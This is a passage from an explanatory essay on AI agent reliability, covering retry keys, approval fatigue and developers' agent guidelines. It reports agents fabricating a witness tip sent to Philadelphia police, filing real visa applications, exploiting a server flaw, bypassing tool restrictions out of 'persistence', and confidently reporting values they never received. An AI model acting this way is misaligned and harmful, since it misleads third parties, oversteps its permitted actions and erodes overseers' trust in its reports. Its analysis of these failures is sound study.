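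The key only works if it stays the same across attempts. After a timeout, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but with identical details each time in only 1.1%. An agent that writes a new key whenever it rewrites the request would lose the protection, so it is safer for ordinary software to create one key for each bill and attach it to every attempt.

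A key also can't get the bill paid if the bank stays unreachable. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of faults in agents' tool actions, is named for this difference between preventing a duplicate and completing the task. If neither the check nor the retry gets an answer before the deadline, the agent should tell the customer that the payment's status is unknown, which is more useful than reporting success or failure.

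An agent that emails a stranger has no way to check the message's status or undo it. For actions like this, the agent has to check before it acts, for instance by showing the user a draft.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem with a web form in 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October 2026, describes things Claude did on real websites during tests and the company's own work. In one group of cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. In the others, it exploited a software flaw on a server, reached restricted data or got around the limits of a web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

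The best-known case, detailed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in Kraishan's tests. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for sending tips to the police. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

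Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. The police found it in the website's records, filed as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Missing feedback explains the delay in discovering the tip better than it explains why the model sent it. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, so they had no way to reply. The spam filter then caught the message, which removed the last likely source of a complaint. Anthropic could still have found the tip in its own records of the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a review of such transcripts later revealed the wider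 pattern. As with Knight Capital's unread e-mails, the information existed but nobody acted on it.

No later signal could have prevented the first submission, though. The model made up a witness statement and submitted it through a live form while all its tools were working. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone, but that this view may change. The test's design was also at fault, since it sent a model to random live pages with a list of prohibitions that had an obvious gap.

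Feedback might have helped more in another case. EconoTimes reports that models filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them. If someone had noticed the first application within a few weeks, the other 19 might not have been filed. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, attributes the applications to practice environments that failed to load. If that is right, the agents should have stopped when they lost the setting that made their actions harmless, but they kept acting.

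Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A restriction is already a clear signal, so better feedback wouldn't solve this problem. More serious incidents earlier in the year support that view. When Anthropic edited the record of one cybersecurity exercise to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

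Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it had described. It acknowledged that training alone isn't enough, at least for now. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification. To estimate how common such actions are, outsiders would also need to know how many test runs ended without trouble.

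### What developers ask of their agents

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave. It asks Claude to look for ways to keep working rather than stop whenever it is unsure. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests leaving a question for someone or making choices that are easy to reverse. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't complete a task within the rules, it should report this and not bypass a safeguard.

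OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and making a mistake while carrying it out. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. To limit the harm from mistakes, it should control side effects, stay within bounds and express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

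Both companies therefore want an agent's caution to depend on the action. An agent can guess at the layout of a report, but should pause before deleting the only copy. This is a better rule than acting less in general. Another advantage is that the agent pauses before acting, when it doesn't yet need feedback about the result.

The measured behaviour falls short of these rules in at least two ways. The persistence that Anthropic reports is the opposite of its constitution's guidance for tasks that can't be done within the rules. Agents also fail to express uncertainty when they confidently report values they never received. This second comparison is looser, because the fault tests weren't designed to check compliance with either document. Kraishan tested Claude but no OpenAI model, and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in *ReliabilityBench*, is older than the October 2025 version of the Model Spec.

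A rule about irreversible actions also works only if the agent recognises that an action is irreversible. Deleting a database is an obvious case, but a false witness statement sent through a web form is easier to miss. Nobody can reliably retract the statement once a detective has read it, yet it looks like a harmless short message, and the test's instructions used the word "destructive", which does not obviously describe a message.

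### The cost of stopping to ask

An agent could avoid many of these mistakes by stopping at every doubtful result, but most of the stops would be unnecessary. In Kraishan's tests, agents reported a problem after 26.8% of the successful calls that the study examined. If 50 of every 1,000 tool results contained a plausible wrong value, an agent that stopped whenever it reported a problem would, at Kraishan's rates, stop for about 29 of the 50 wrong results and about 255 of the 950 correct ones. About nine in ten stops would be false alarms, and the agent would miss the other 21 wrong values.

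Each stop wastes more time when nobody is there to answer. If an agent works alone for ten hours overnight and gets a doubtful result every two hours on average, it would lose about eight of the ten hours by halting at the first one until morning. It would lose much less by setting the doubtful part aside and continuing with the rest, as long as the rest doesn't depend on that part. In a large fleet of agents, questions can also pile up faster than people answer them, as they did for Waymo's robotaxis.

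Frequent questions also change how people answer. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But a person who has clicked "approve" many times in a row has little reason to study the next request closely, and Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for automating some of these decisions.

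Another of its studies, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it can't stop the agent from submitting a form while nobody is watching.

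The number of approval requests affects how carefully people review them. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one properly, approving everything takes 33 minutes, and few people will keep that up for weeks. If only the five actions that are hard to reverse need approval, the person can spend a full minute on each and finish in five minutes. The agent's software can handle many of the others with status checks and request keys.
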